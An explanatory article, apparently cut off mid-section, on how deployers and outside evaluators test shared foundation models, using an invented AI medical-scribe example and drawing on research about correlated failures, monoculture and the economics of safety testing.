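# Testing shared foundation models downstream: what deployers and outside evaluators find that developers miss

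## The developer, the deployer and the outside tester

A foundation model is an AI model that one organisation trains on a large, varied dataset and many others adapt or build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A single model may draft letters for a bank, answer questions for an airline and summarise consultations for a hospital, and the people who use these products often do not know which model they are using.

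Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the common base for many specialised ones. The word was also meant as a caution, since a badly laid foundation endangers whatever stands on it. They worried that every model adapted from a shared one would "blindly" inherit its flaws, making the shared model a single point of failure.

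A model used in thousands of products repeats its faults in each of them, but thousands of organisations could also test it, as could academics, journalists and government institutes. It is not obvious whether these testers find faults that the developer missed, or whether their findings reach someone who can fix the model. A hospital may have no time to test, a researcher may see only the model's replies, and a second tester may have the same blind spots as the first. Studies of shared failure examine this last possibility directly.

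### From the training run to the consulting room

In an invented example, a hospital buys an assistant that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Real products like this, known as AI scribes, are already common. Gordon (2026), in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, describes one from a family physician's point of view. An app records the conversation, and speech-recognition software distinguishes the voices and transcribes them. A large language model (a foundation model for text) then turns the transcript into a note in the standard format for that kind of visit.

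The hospital's assistant is built on a model from a developer that has never dealt with the hospital. The developer collects text and trains the model on it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The developer then trains the model further to make it better at following instructions, adds safeguards such as filters that block certain requests, and runs its own tests.

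A developer can release a model in one of two ways. It can keep the weights and sell access through an interface (an API), so that customers send text to its servers, or to those of a cloud company, and pay for the replies. Or it can publish the weights as a file that others can download, run and alter. A developer that keeps the weights can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, but it can also change a model that a hospital has just finished testing. Once the weights are public, the developer can still issue a corrected version, but everyone who holds the old one decides separately whether to switch.

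In the example, a smaller company, the scribe firm, buys access through the interface and builds the product. It writes the instructions that accompany each transcript, supplies templates for the notes and connects the software to the hospital's records. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists other possible functions, including attaching clinical codes, drafting referral letters and drawing extra context from the patient's record. The hospital configures the product and trains its staff. Under the same guidance, it should also make sure users review and approve what the product writes, and collect and analyse its own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The patient, who did not choose any of these companies, may well read the resulting letter.

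Real chains vary. The diagram in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) has a separate layer for the host (the company whose machines run the model), and one company may occupy several layers.

The meaning of "deployer" also varies. The scribe firm and the hospital are both deployers in the ordinary sense, since each uses the model in its own product or service. EU law defines the term more narrowly, as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. By the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act, the hospital is a deployer and the scribe firm is a "downstream provider". In *California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, to "deploy" means to make a frontier model available to others, which is what the developer does.

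### Who can test, and what they can see

The developer's own staff can test a model before anyone else, starting with the earliest training run. They know what went into the training data, and they can argue for a delay if they dislike a result. But they have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company that wants to release the model.

Some outside evaluators work under an agreement with the developer, which may pay them or give them access before release. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, developers make these arrangements to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement their own expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute is warier of evaluators whom the developer hires, because how critical they are will depend on what the developer asks for, explicitly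 or implicitly. A government institute may also test by agreement with the developer, but it has its own priorities. California law now requires large frontier developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, although those evaluators may have seen little.

An unaffiliated researcher, such as an academic or a journalist, can test without an invitation and choose the questions, but normally has to wait until the model is on sale. Deployers test because they have a product to sell or a purchase to justify. The scribe firm needs to know whether its notes are good enough, and the hospital needs to decide whether to buy the assistant and keep using it.

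| Party | When it can test | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | From the first training run | Weights, training data, its own test results | Weights, safeguards, date of release |
| Host | Once it runs the model | The machines and software that run the model | That software and hardware |
| Evaluator under agreement | Often before release, for a limited time | Whatever the agreement grants | Nothing directly; it advises the developer |
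| Unaffiliated researcher | Usually after release | Replies only, or the weights if they are public | Its own copy of public weights |
| Scribe firm | While it builds and sells the product | Replies, transcripts, its own instructions and templates | Instructions, templates, tools, choice of model |
| Hospital | During a pilot and in daily use | Finished notes, patient records, doctors' corrections | Settings, working practices, whether to keep the product |

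No row of the table covers the whole chain. Neumann and Singh observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

Testers describe their access to a model in terms borrowed from software security, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out for AI. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The scribe firm has this kind of access when it uses the paid interface. With white-box access, a tester can inspect or alter the weights and the model's internal activity, for instance by training the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability appears. Grey-box access lies between the two; a tester might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, but not the weights. The paper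 adds a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about the model's history and use, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Downloadable weights give a researcher white-box access but may reveal nothing about the training data. Black-box access hides how a system's components fit together, so a tester cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nonetheless treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it at least yields evidence about the particular system under review. Time and information also matter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat both as separate from access to the model, and their scale for time runs from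 no access before release to more than twenty working days. Measuring how deeper access affects what testers find requires experiments.

Access to the model's internals is also only one kind of advantage. The hospital can't see the weights, but its doctors were in the room and know what the patient said, which an evaluator with full access to the weights does not.

### One wrong note, three possible causes

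These errors can be very small. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports a case from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning the test found no nerve damage of a certain kind. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient learned of a condition that the test had not found. Because the notes in such cases are fluent and plausible, a busy doctor glancing at them is more likely to miss the error.

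Suppose something similar happens with the hospital's assistant. A patient mentions that she stopped taking warfarin, a blood thinner, in March, but the draft note lists it among her current medicines. The mistake could have arisen in any of three places.

It may be a base fault (a fault in the trained model itself). Perhaps the model tends to drop words such as "stopped" and "no longer" when it summarizes a long conversation. Every product built on the model may inherit that tendency, including products outside medicine. A legal assistant, for example, might report a withdrawn claim as still active.

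It may instead be a serving fault, which is a problem in the hardware or software that runs the model rather than in the trained weights. A language model produces a probability for each possible next word, and separate software picks one. If that software has a bug on some of the host's machines, the note may come out wrong even if the model gives "stopped" by far the highest probability. The error would then affect customers whose requests reached those machines, and the same weights would work properly elsewhere.

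It may instead be an application fault, caused by something the scribe firm or the hospital added. The template may include an instruction to list every drug mentioned under "current medicines". The product may pull in an old prescription list that still includes warfarin. The speech recogniser may have mistranscribed what the patient said, so that the language model accurately summarised a wrong transcript. Other firms' products would be unaffected unless those firms had made the same choice.

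The scribe firm can partly tell these apart. It can send the saved transcript to the model again with a plain request for a summary, leaving out the template and the old prescriptions, and repeat this many times because replies vary. If the error disappears, the template or the prescriptions probably caused it. If it persists, the firm can try the same model at another host, if there is one. Seeing the same error there suggests that the weights are the cause. If only the developer runs the model, the firm cannot make this last comparison and has to ask the developer.

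The three categories can overlap in practice. Neumann and Singh stress that components interact, and that a combination can produce behaviour that no component shows when tested alone. For example, the model might have a slight tendency to drop "stopped" that is too weak to notice in ordinary summaries but becomes a regular error when the scribe firm asks for very short notes. The fault is probably in both the model and the firm's instructions. Either company could fix the note, but only a change to the model would help the next firm that asks for brevity.

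### What counts as a missed fault

A missed fault is one that was present at release and that the developer either did not find in its own tests or found but did not act on. This excludes faults introduced later, such as a bad template that the scribe firm writes a year after release or a serving bug that arrives with a software update. A deployer may help patients by catching either, but this is not evidence that the developer's tests before release were deficient.

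Developers miss faults in several ways, and the differences bear on what another tester could add.

The developer may not have thought to check whether summaries of medical conversations keep past and present treatment distinct. A tester with different knowledge, such as a pharmacist, might find the problem in an afternoon with only black-box access.

The developer may also have tested for a fault and missed it. For example, it might have run five hundred medical conversations through the model when the error appears once in ten thousand, or only in a type of conversation absent from the test. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negatives" for dangerous capabilities that exist but remain undetected, and the same idea applies to ordinary faults. To find such a fault, a second tester needs more cases, different cases or a better method, because repeating the developer's test would mostly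 produce the same result.

In other cases the developer noticed the fault, such as a few dropped words, but judged it rare or harmless and released the model on schedule without fixing it. Experts interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that evaluations may not always meaningfully change company practice or release decisions. An outside tester who reports such a fault tells the developer nothing new, but the report may still matter if it shows that the harm is worse than the developer assumed, or if it reaches hospitals that didn't know about the problem.

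A hospital that finds the warfarin error cannot tell whether the developer overlooked it, looked for it without finding it, or had already recorded it as a known issue. Only the developer's records would show which, so claims that an outsider found something "the developer missed" often rest on an assumption about what the developer knew.

### Why the developer's tests cannot cover every use

Part of the difficulty is that no one can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Language models process text in units, each a word or a piece of one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 units, there are 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, possible inputs of just twenty units, and the transcript of a consultation runs to thousands of units.

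This overstates the problem, since nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no user will send. A tester can do well by concentrating on inputs that people do send. But the mix of such inputs, known as the operational profile, differs from one use to another, and the developer does not know most of the uses. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a different organisation may adapt the model for purposes its makers never foresaw. They proposed that developers measure performance on a representative set of likely uses and publish the results, much as manufacturers issue data sheets for metals and plastics. This is a sensible way to catch faults that show up almost anywhere, but it helps less with the hospital's mixture of regional accents, local drug names, interruptions by relatives and half-finished sentences, or with a template that the scribe firm had not yet written when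 the model came out.

Monitoring the model after release does not fully close the gap either. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the transcript and the faulty note may both pass through them, and a careful reader could spot the dropped word if the developer's contracts allow staff to look. But if the speech recogniser misheard the patient, the note will match the transcript, and only someone who was in the room, or who knows her medicines, can tell that it is wrong.

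## Theory: when another tester finds a fault the first one missed

A little arithmetic shows how much the operational profile matters. If a fault appears in a fraction q of a tester's inputs, and the tester runs n randomly chosen tests, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

since (1 − q)<sup>n</sup> is the chance that every test passes. Suppose the hospital's model turns a stopped medicine into a current one in 1 of every 500 medical consultations, and makes no similar error elsewhere. Suppose also that consultations make up 1 in 200 of the developer's test inputs. The developer then meets the error at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 tests give it about a 10% chance of seeing it. The scribe firm, which tests on consultations alone, has about an 86% chance with only 1,000 tests. To match that, the developer would need roughly 200,000.

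The formula holds only if whoever reads the output recognises the error. If the firm's reviewers notice only one in four wrong notes, the effective rate drops to 1 in 2,000 and the firm's chance to about 39%. The formula also applies only to random tests, and a tester with a good hunch can do much better. A pharmacist who suspects trouble with discontinued drugs might write fifty conversations, all about those drugs. If the error appears in a tenth of them, she will almost certainly find it.

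A small tester can therefore be more likely than a large one to find a fault that is common in the small tester's field. Estimating how much a second tester adds across all the faults in a model is harder, because the two testers may find and miss the same ones.

### Why testers miss the same faults

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The technique works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why engineers should not expect the failures to differ in this way, even when the teams never communicate.

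For each input x, they defined an intensity θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. Two versions picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)<sup>2</sup>. Averaged over the inputs that users send, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ<sup>2</sup>] = (E[θ])<sup>2</sup> + Var(θ)

If the versions failed independently, there would be only the first term. The second term, the variance in difficulty, is never negative and is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. This can happen even if the teams did not copy each other or read the same textbook.

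Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the argument to the search for faults in a single program. Here θ(i) is the probability that a tester misses fault i. Suppose that half the faults are easy and half are hard, and that a tester finds each easy fault with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.1. The tester misses 50% of the faults on average. If a second tester of the same kind missed faults independently of the first, the pair would miss 25%. In fact they miss 41%, because they both miss an easy fault 1% of the time and a hard one 81% of the time. Ten such testers still miss about 17% of the faults, almost all of them hard, when they would miss only about 0.1% if their misses were independent.

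The result changes if the second tester finds different things hard. Littlewood had already worked out this case for separately written programs, with Douglas Miller. For testers A and B, the general formula is

P(both miss) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if the testers struggle with the same faults and negative if each is good at finding what the other finds hard. In the example, if B finds the faults A finds hard with probability 0.9 and the ones A finds easy with probability 0.1, B is no better than A on average. Yet together they miss only 9% of the faults, fewer than the ten similar testers miss. Whoever pays for extra testing should therefore care at least as much about how the testers differ as about how many there are.

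Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 students read code and 36 ran tests to find eight planted faults in each of two programs. Some faults were easy for one group and nearly invisible to the other. In one case, 15% of the readers missed the fault, compared with 94% of the testers. For the program with that fault, the figures imply that two readers would miss 25.3% of the faults, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. If the two methods' misses were independent, the mixed pair would miss 21.7%. In the other program, where the two groups' difficulties overlapped a little, the mixed pair did slightly worse than independence predicts (19.9% against 19.4%), but still better than two people using the same method. It is encouraging that mixing methods helped in both programs, although the experiment was small and the results for pairs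 were calculated from individual miss rates, not observed.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested the original theory again with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The new experiment used agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test and were each run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

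Many of the shared failures had the same cause. The specification required the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Programs from different companies and in different programming languages made this mistake. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Voting does not protect against the circle mistake when two of the three programs make it.

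### A new tester as a new environment

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, gave a reason to expect a new tester to find faults even after someone else has tested for a long time. In their model, a bug that affects a fraction E of tests has a probability of about e<sup>−Et</sup> of surviving t tests. After 10,000 tests, a bug that affects 1 in 1,000 tests has almost no chance of having survived, while one that affects 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs with rates near 1/t, because testing has removed the more common ones and the rarer ones seldom appear. The total failure rate of a large program falls only as k/t, so making the program ten times more reliable takes ten times as many tests. The constant k depends on the program's initial quality and the scope of the testing.

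All of this assumes a fixed way of choosing tests. The surviving bugs are rare in the first tester's environment but may be common in the next one's. Brady and colleagues compare this to natural selection, in which a species loses the defects that harm it in its present environment and keeps the others until the environment changes. Testing likewise removes the fewest bugs consistent with passing the tests, which is their version of Murphy's law. They conclude that a tester's failure figures are almost useless for predicting how the program will behave for a customer whose inputs are quite different.

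A foundation model's long record of passing its developer's tests is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in the hospital. The scribe firm can expect to find faults quickly at first and then more slowly, as the developer did.

The mathematics does not show how much environments differ in practice, so Brady and colleagues rely on their experience as software developers, in which a second tester often finds important bugs soon after the first has finished. Records of bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report faults) offer a better test. The model also assumes that engineers fix each bug without causing others. This is a strong assumption for a foundation model, because retraining it to correct one error can change its other answers, including ones that earlier testers had approved.

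They also infer that testers are more efficient working in parallel than one after another, because each then finds bugs more often. Deployers usually test after the developer, when most of the faults that are common everywhere have gone. Deployers may therefore find fewer faults per test than the developer did, but more of what they find will be specific to their own use.

### Estimating what both testers missed

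Two testers who compare their lists can estimate how many faults neither has found. Suppose one finds 40 faults and the other 30, with 12 in common. The first tester found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If the first tester also found 40% of all the faults, there must be about 100. The two lists contain 58 different faults, so about 42 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

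The estimate assumes that the testers find faults independently, and it is too low when the same faults are hard for both. Both testers will then find mostly the easy faults, so their lists will overlap heavily and they will wrongly conclude that few faults remain. The table shows how large the error can be for a model with 100 faults. As before, the first tester finds each of 50 faults with probability 0.9 and each of the other 50 with probability 0.1. Each tester finds 50 faults on average, and the other figures are also averages.

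| Second tester | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same faults hard | 41 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
| Finds every fault equally hard | 25 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Finds the opposite faults hard | 9 | 278 | 187 | 9 |

The pair of testers in the first row missed the most faults, 41, yet they would get the most reassuring estimate and report that they had found nearly everything. The pair in the last row would be alarmed for no good reason.

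The estimate can also err in the other direction if testers don't agree on what counts as the same fault. If a hospital reports that the model lists stopped medicines as current, and a law firm reports that it treats withdrawn claims as active, both may have found the same fault in the base model. With black-box access, neither can easily tell. Counting the fault twice makes the overlap look smaller and the estimate larger.

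### Shared benchmarks and model judges

Two evaluators who run the same public benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) are an extreme case of shared difficulty. Both will probably find any fault the questions can expose, but they will miss the others, and so will anyone else who runs the same benchmark. A second run is still useful because it can show whether the developer reported its score honestly.

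In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) lists shared test suites, overlapping training data and a common base model as things that can give two systems the same blind spots. Standards for checking software cover the tester's technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer, but two firms can be independent in all three ways and still license the same model. Ghanem proposes measuring independence directly, by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else has planted. A ratio above 1 would mean that builder and checker share blind spots. The proposal rests on the covariance formula above, and Ghanem did not run an experiment.

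Others have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, mostly on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points, so buying a checker from another company removes only a small part of the shared error. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since accurate models that all reject the official answer are sometimes right.

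Newer studies show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. One of the three models, GPT-4o, is also old now.

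Shared errors matter most when evaluators use models as judges to grade another model's answers. By a standard formula, a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation r is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more judges of the same sort would barely help, because the formula's value never rises above 1/r, or about 2.6 here.

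*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, with ten judges worth 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the instruction style or the random seed used in training still did not eliminate the shared errors.

But some pairs of models are much more alike than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. Among four example pairs on a set of hard science questions, this rate ranged from 2% to 47%. An evaluator who measures it before choosing a judge could do much better than one who chooses by company name.

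A judge that shares a model's errors also distorts its scores. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. They also underrated models stronger than themselves, sometimes marking correct answers wrong. So if the scribe firm asks a sibling of its model to check the notes, the sibling may miss the errors the firm needs it to catch. It might do better than this suggests, since comparing a note with a transcript is a different task from writing the note, and the studies above mostly measured answers to exam-style questions.

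*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) helps explain when a second model is worth having. Some errors come from chance in the training process, and training again on the same data can remove them. Others come from gaps in the data. If a rare group makes up a fraction p of the population, a random sample of n people contains none of them with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If it contains none, every model trained on that sample may fail on the group, and retraining on it will not help. The same formula gives the chance that n tests all miss a fault. If the developer draws its tests from the same source as its training data, a group too rare for the model to learn about is probably also too rare to show up in the tests.

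Evaluators have ways around these limits. Ghanem argues that conventional programs and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. A simple script could flag every medicine that appears near the word "stopped" in a transcript, though it would not catch other errors. In the Colombian study, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but evaluators could instead send a note to a pharmacist whenever any model disagrees, as long as there are few enough disagreements for the pharmacist to read.

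### The dispute over monoculture

Research on algorithmic monoculture addresses the wider question of whether it is bad for many organisations to rely on one algorithm. The usual worry is a shock that makes everyone fail at once, like a disease in a field planted with one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm without any shock.

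In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. They proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though their hires will be worse on average than if neither had used it. This holds however accurate the firms' own rankings are.

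The harm falls on the firm that hires second. If it uses the shared list, it takes the second name and inherits any mistake in the order, whereas making its own list gives it an independent opinion. When two independent lists of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either is on average better than the second name on that same list. The paradox arises only when the algorithm's advantage is modest, since a perfect shared list would give both firms the best people available. A second tester is valuable for much the same reason as a second list, and two firms that each choose the best tool on the market may both lose that benefit.

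Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether systems that share components, such as a foundation model, tend to fail the same people, an effect they call outcome homogenisation. They divided the number of people whom every system failed by the number expected if each system kept its error rate but erred independently. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance.

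In their first experiments, they trained simple models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same population. Sharing the records generally, though not always, increased homogenisation, but the models' accuracy was almost identical, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group disparities could miss people who fare badly under every model.

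The experiments with shared foundation models gave mixed results. For photographs of faces, models trained from scratch on the same photographs gave more homogeneous results than models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the models trained from scratch had learned quirks of that one dataset, while the foundation model had seen far more varied images. For both images and text, training a small classifier on top of the unchanged shared model gave more homogeneous results than retraining the whole model.

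These models were small by today's standards, and classifying photographs is very different from writing medical notes. But a scribe firm that only adds instructions also leaves the shared weights unchanged, so the less favourable result may be the more relevant one.

Kim and colleagues later simulated hiring with newer models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with well under 1% if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and even perfect judges would all have rejected them.

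Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. Their main point is that the number of jobs does not depend on the number of algorithms. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next. Monoculture may change who is left out, but whether it is more likely to exclude an entire social group depends on the assumptions about the algorithms. A single shared algorithm is worse if every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom. If none does, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still might.

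They take another objection more seriously, which is that a variety of algorithms draws on more information than a single one, as a crowd does. Combining the algorithms into one system could do at least as well. They are unsure, however, whether this is practical.

The argument about jobs depends on jobs being scarce, but accurate medical notes aren't scarce. One hospital getting an accurate note doesn't prevent another from getting one, so a fault in a shared model can simultaneously harm patients in every hospital that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan's reply therefore does little to reduce the concern about faults in the base model.

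Another of their points applies much better here. They suggest that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes can be traced to one ranking instead of the interaction of many. Suppose 100 hospitals each check 1,000 notes for a fault that appears once in 100,000 notes. If they all use the same model, together they have run 100,000 tests for the same fault, with a 63% chance that at least one hospital finds it. If each uses a different model with its own fault at that rate, they will find on average one of the 100 faults.

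Even with a shared model, though, each hospital has only a 1% chance of seeing the fault, and one that finds a single wrong note among 1,000 may well dismiss it as a random error. To benefit from all that testing, someone has to collect the hospitals' reports and notice when two of them describe the same fault.

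## Theory: who has a reason to pay for testing a shared model

A deployer that tests for a fault in the base model pays the whole cost of testing, but what it learns is useful to every deployer of that model. A corrected model also reaches all of them, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call this kind of good a public good, and they expect people acting separately to buy too little of it.

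Suppose a fault in the base model will cost each of 50 deployers $20,000 if it isn't fixed. A $100,000 test would find the fault with probability 0.8, and the developer would fix it if it were found. The test is worth 0.8 × $20,000, or $16,000, to a single deployer, so no deployer runs it. Its value to all 50 together is $800,000, eight times its cost.

The outcome changes if one deployer has more than $125,000 at stake, because it will then pay for the whole test itself. For example, the test is worth $320,000 to a deployer that stands to lose $400,000. The other deployers then benefit for free, but only from the search for faults that hurt the large deployer. A bank, for example, has no reason to look for errors in medical notes.

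The 50 deployers could also split the cost. Each would pay $2,000 and come out $14,000 ahead. But a deployer that stays out while the rest go ahead gains $16,000, so each has a reason to decline. The test is worthwhile for seven members but not for six, who would gain $96,000 together from a test that costs $100,000. A pool might therefore shrink to seven, each paying about $14,300 for a gain of $16,000, while the other 43 pay nothing.

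All this assumes that the finder tells the developer. Suppose instead that a deployer can work around the fault in its own product and expects to take $150,000 of profit from rivals whose products still have it. The test is now worth 0.8 × $170,000, or $136,000, so the deployer runs it. But if it keeps the result private, the other 49 deployers still lose $980,000 in total, and some may spend another $100,000 each looking for the same fault.

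One case in the economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* is a system whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Each party adds effort until the next unit costs more than it is worth to that party alone, so the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) gives the search for software vulnerabilities as an example of this case.

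The effect also appears when deployers can buy tests one at a time. If a fault shows up in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, and each test costs $5 to run and read, a deployer with $20,000 at stake will stop after about 1,390 tests, with a 75% chance of having found the fault. The 50 deployers together would want about 5,300 tests, which would give a 99.5% chance of finding it. Doubling the number of deployers would increase the number of tests they want as a group, but it wouldn't lead to more testing if each decides alone, because after 1,390 tests the next one is worth less than $5 to any single deployer.

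In Varian's sum, one party's effort is a perfect substitute for another's. That is too pessimistic here, because a hospital can't rely on a bank to test medical conversations and so has some reason to test them itself. Free riding should be worst for base faults that appear in almost every use, and mildest for application faults, since a scribe firm that corrects its own template keeps the benefit.

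### Tsoy's model: one developer, many competing deployers

Unlike any single deployer, the developer collects money from all deployers. If it could raise its fees by half of what a fix saves its customers, it would collect an extra $400,000 from the $100,000 test, so it would run the test. But it would not run a test that costs $500,000, even though the fix would save its customers $800,000.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this relationship in detail. In the paper, a developer sells access to one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking.

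The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm separately over the access fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product, perhaps using its private data. Finally, the firms compete by choosing how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy that amount. The developer and the firms each maximise profit and anticipate the later steps.

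Firm i's cost for each unit it sells is

c<sub>i</sub> = a + b / (k<sub>i</sub> + n<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets the penalty for imperfect training. The developer supplies n examples of safety training and the firm adds k<sub>i</sub>. The exponent β determines how quickly more examples reduce accidents. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's general examples because they are less relevant to the firm's work than the firm's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the developer are worth 100 of the firm's. If β is also 0.5, a firm that adds 300 of its own halves the penalty.

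Each firm has a target for the total, k<sub>i</sub> + n<sup>ρ</sup>, and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. When the developer does more, the firm does less, but the total never falls.

The developer may invest too little because it pays for its training before the bargaining starts and recovers only part of the resulting savings through fees. Suppose it charges by subscription and captures half of each firm's gain, with ρ again at 0.5. As long as the firms are still adding their own training, the developer supplies about a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms make up the difference, so the finished products are no less safe, but money is wasted because each firm pays separately for work the developer could have done once for all of them. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, since the firms would together be willing to pay the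 developer to do more training, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment.

Competing firms tend to err in the other direction, investing more in safety than would maximise industry profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so its own profit rises by much more than the industry's. With ten firms and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one firm's costs is worth four times as much to that firm as to the industry. The investment isn't necessarily too high for the public, because industry profit leaves out any harm to customers that the firms don't pay for. More competition doesn't always bring more safety, since it also shrinks the profits that fund the investment.

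Tsoy's main model assumes that only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The developer is not liable and loses no reputation, so it cares about safety only because it can charge higher fees for a safer model. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become predictably less common as training data grows.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never lowers safety, though a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market or lead firms not to use its model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak rules that bind only the deployer can lower safety.

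The basic model has one developer and one deployer. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer raises it further or gives up. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of its own contribution.

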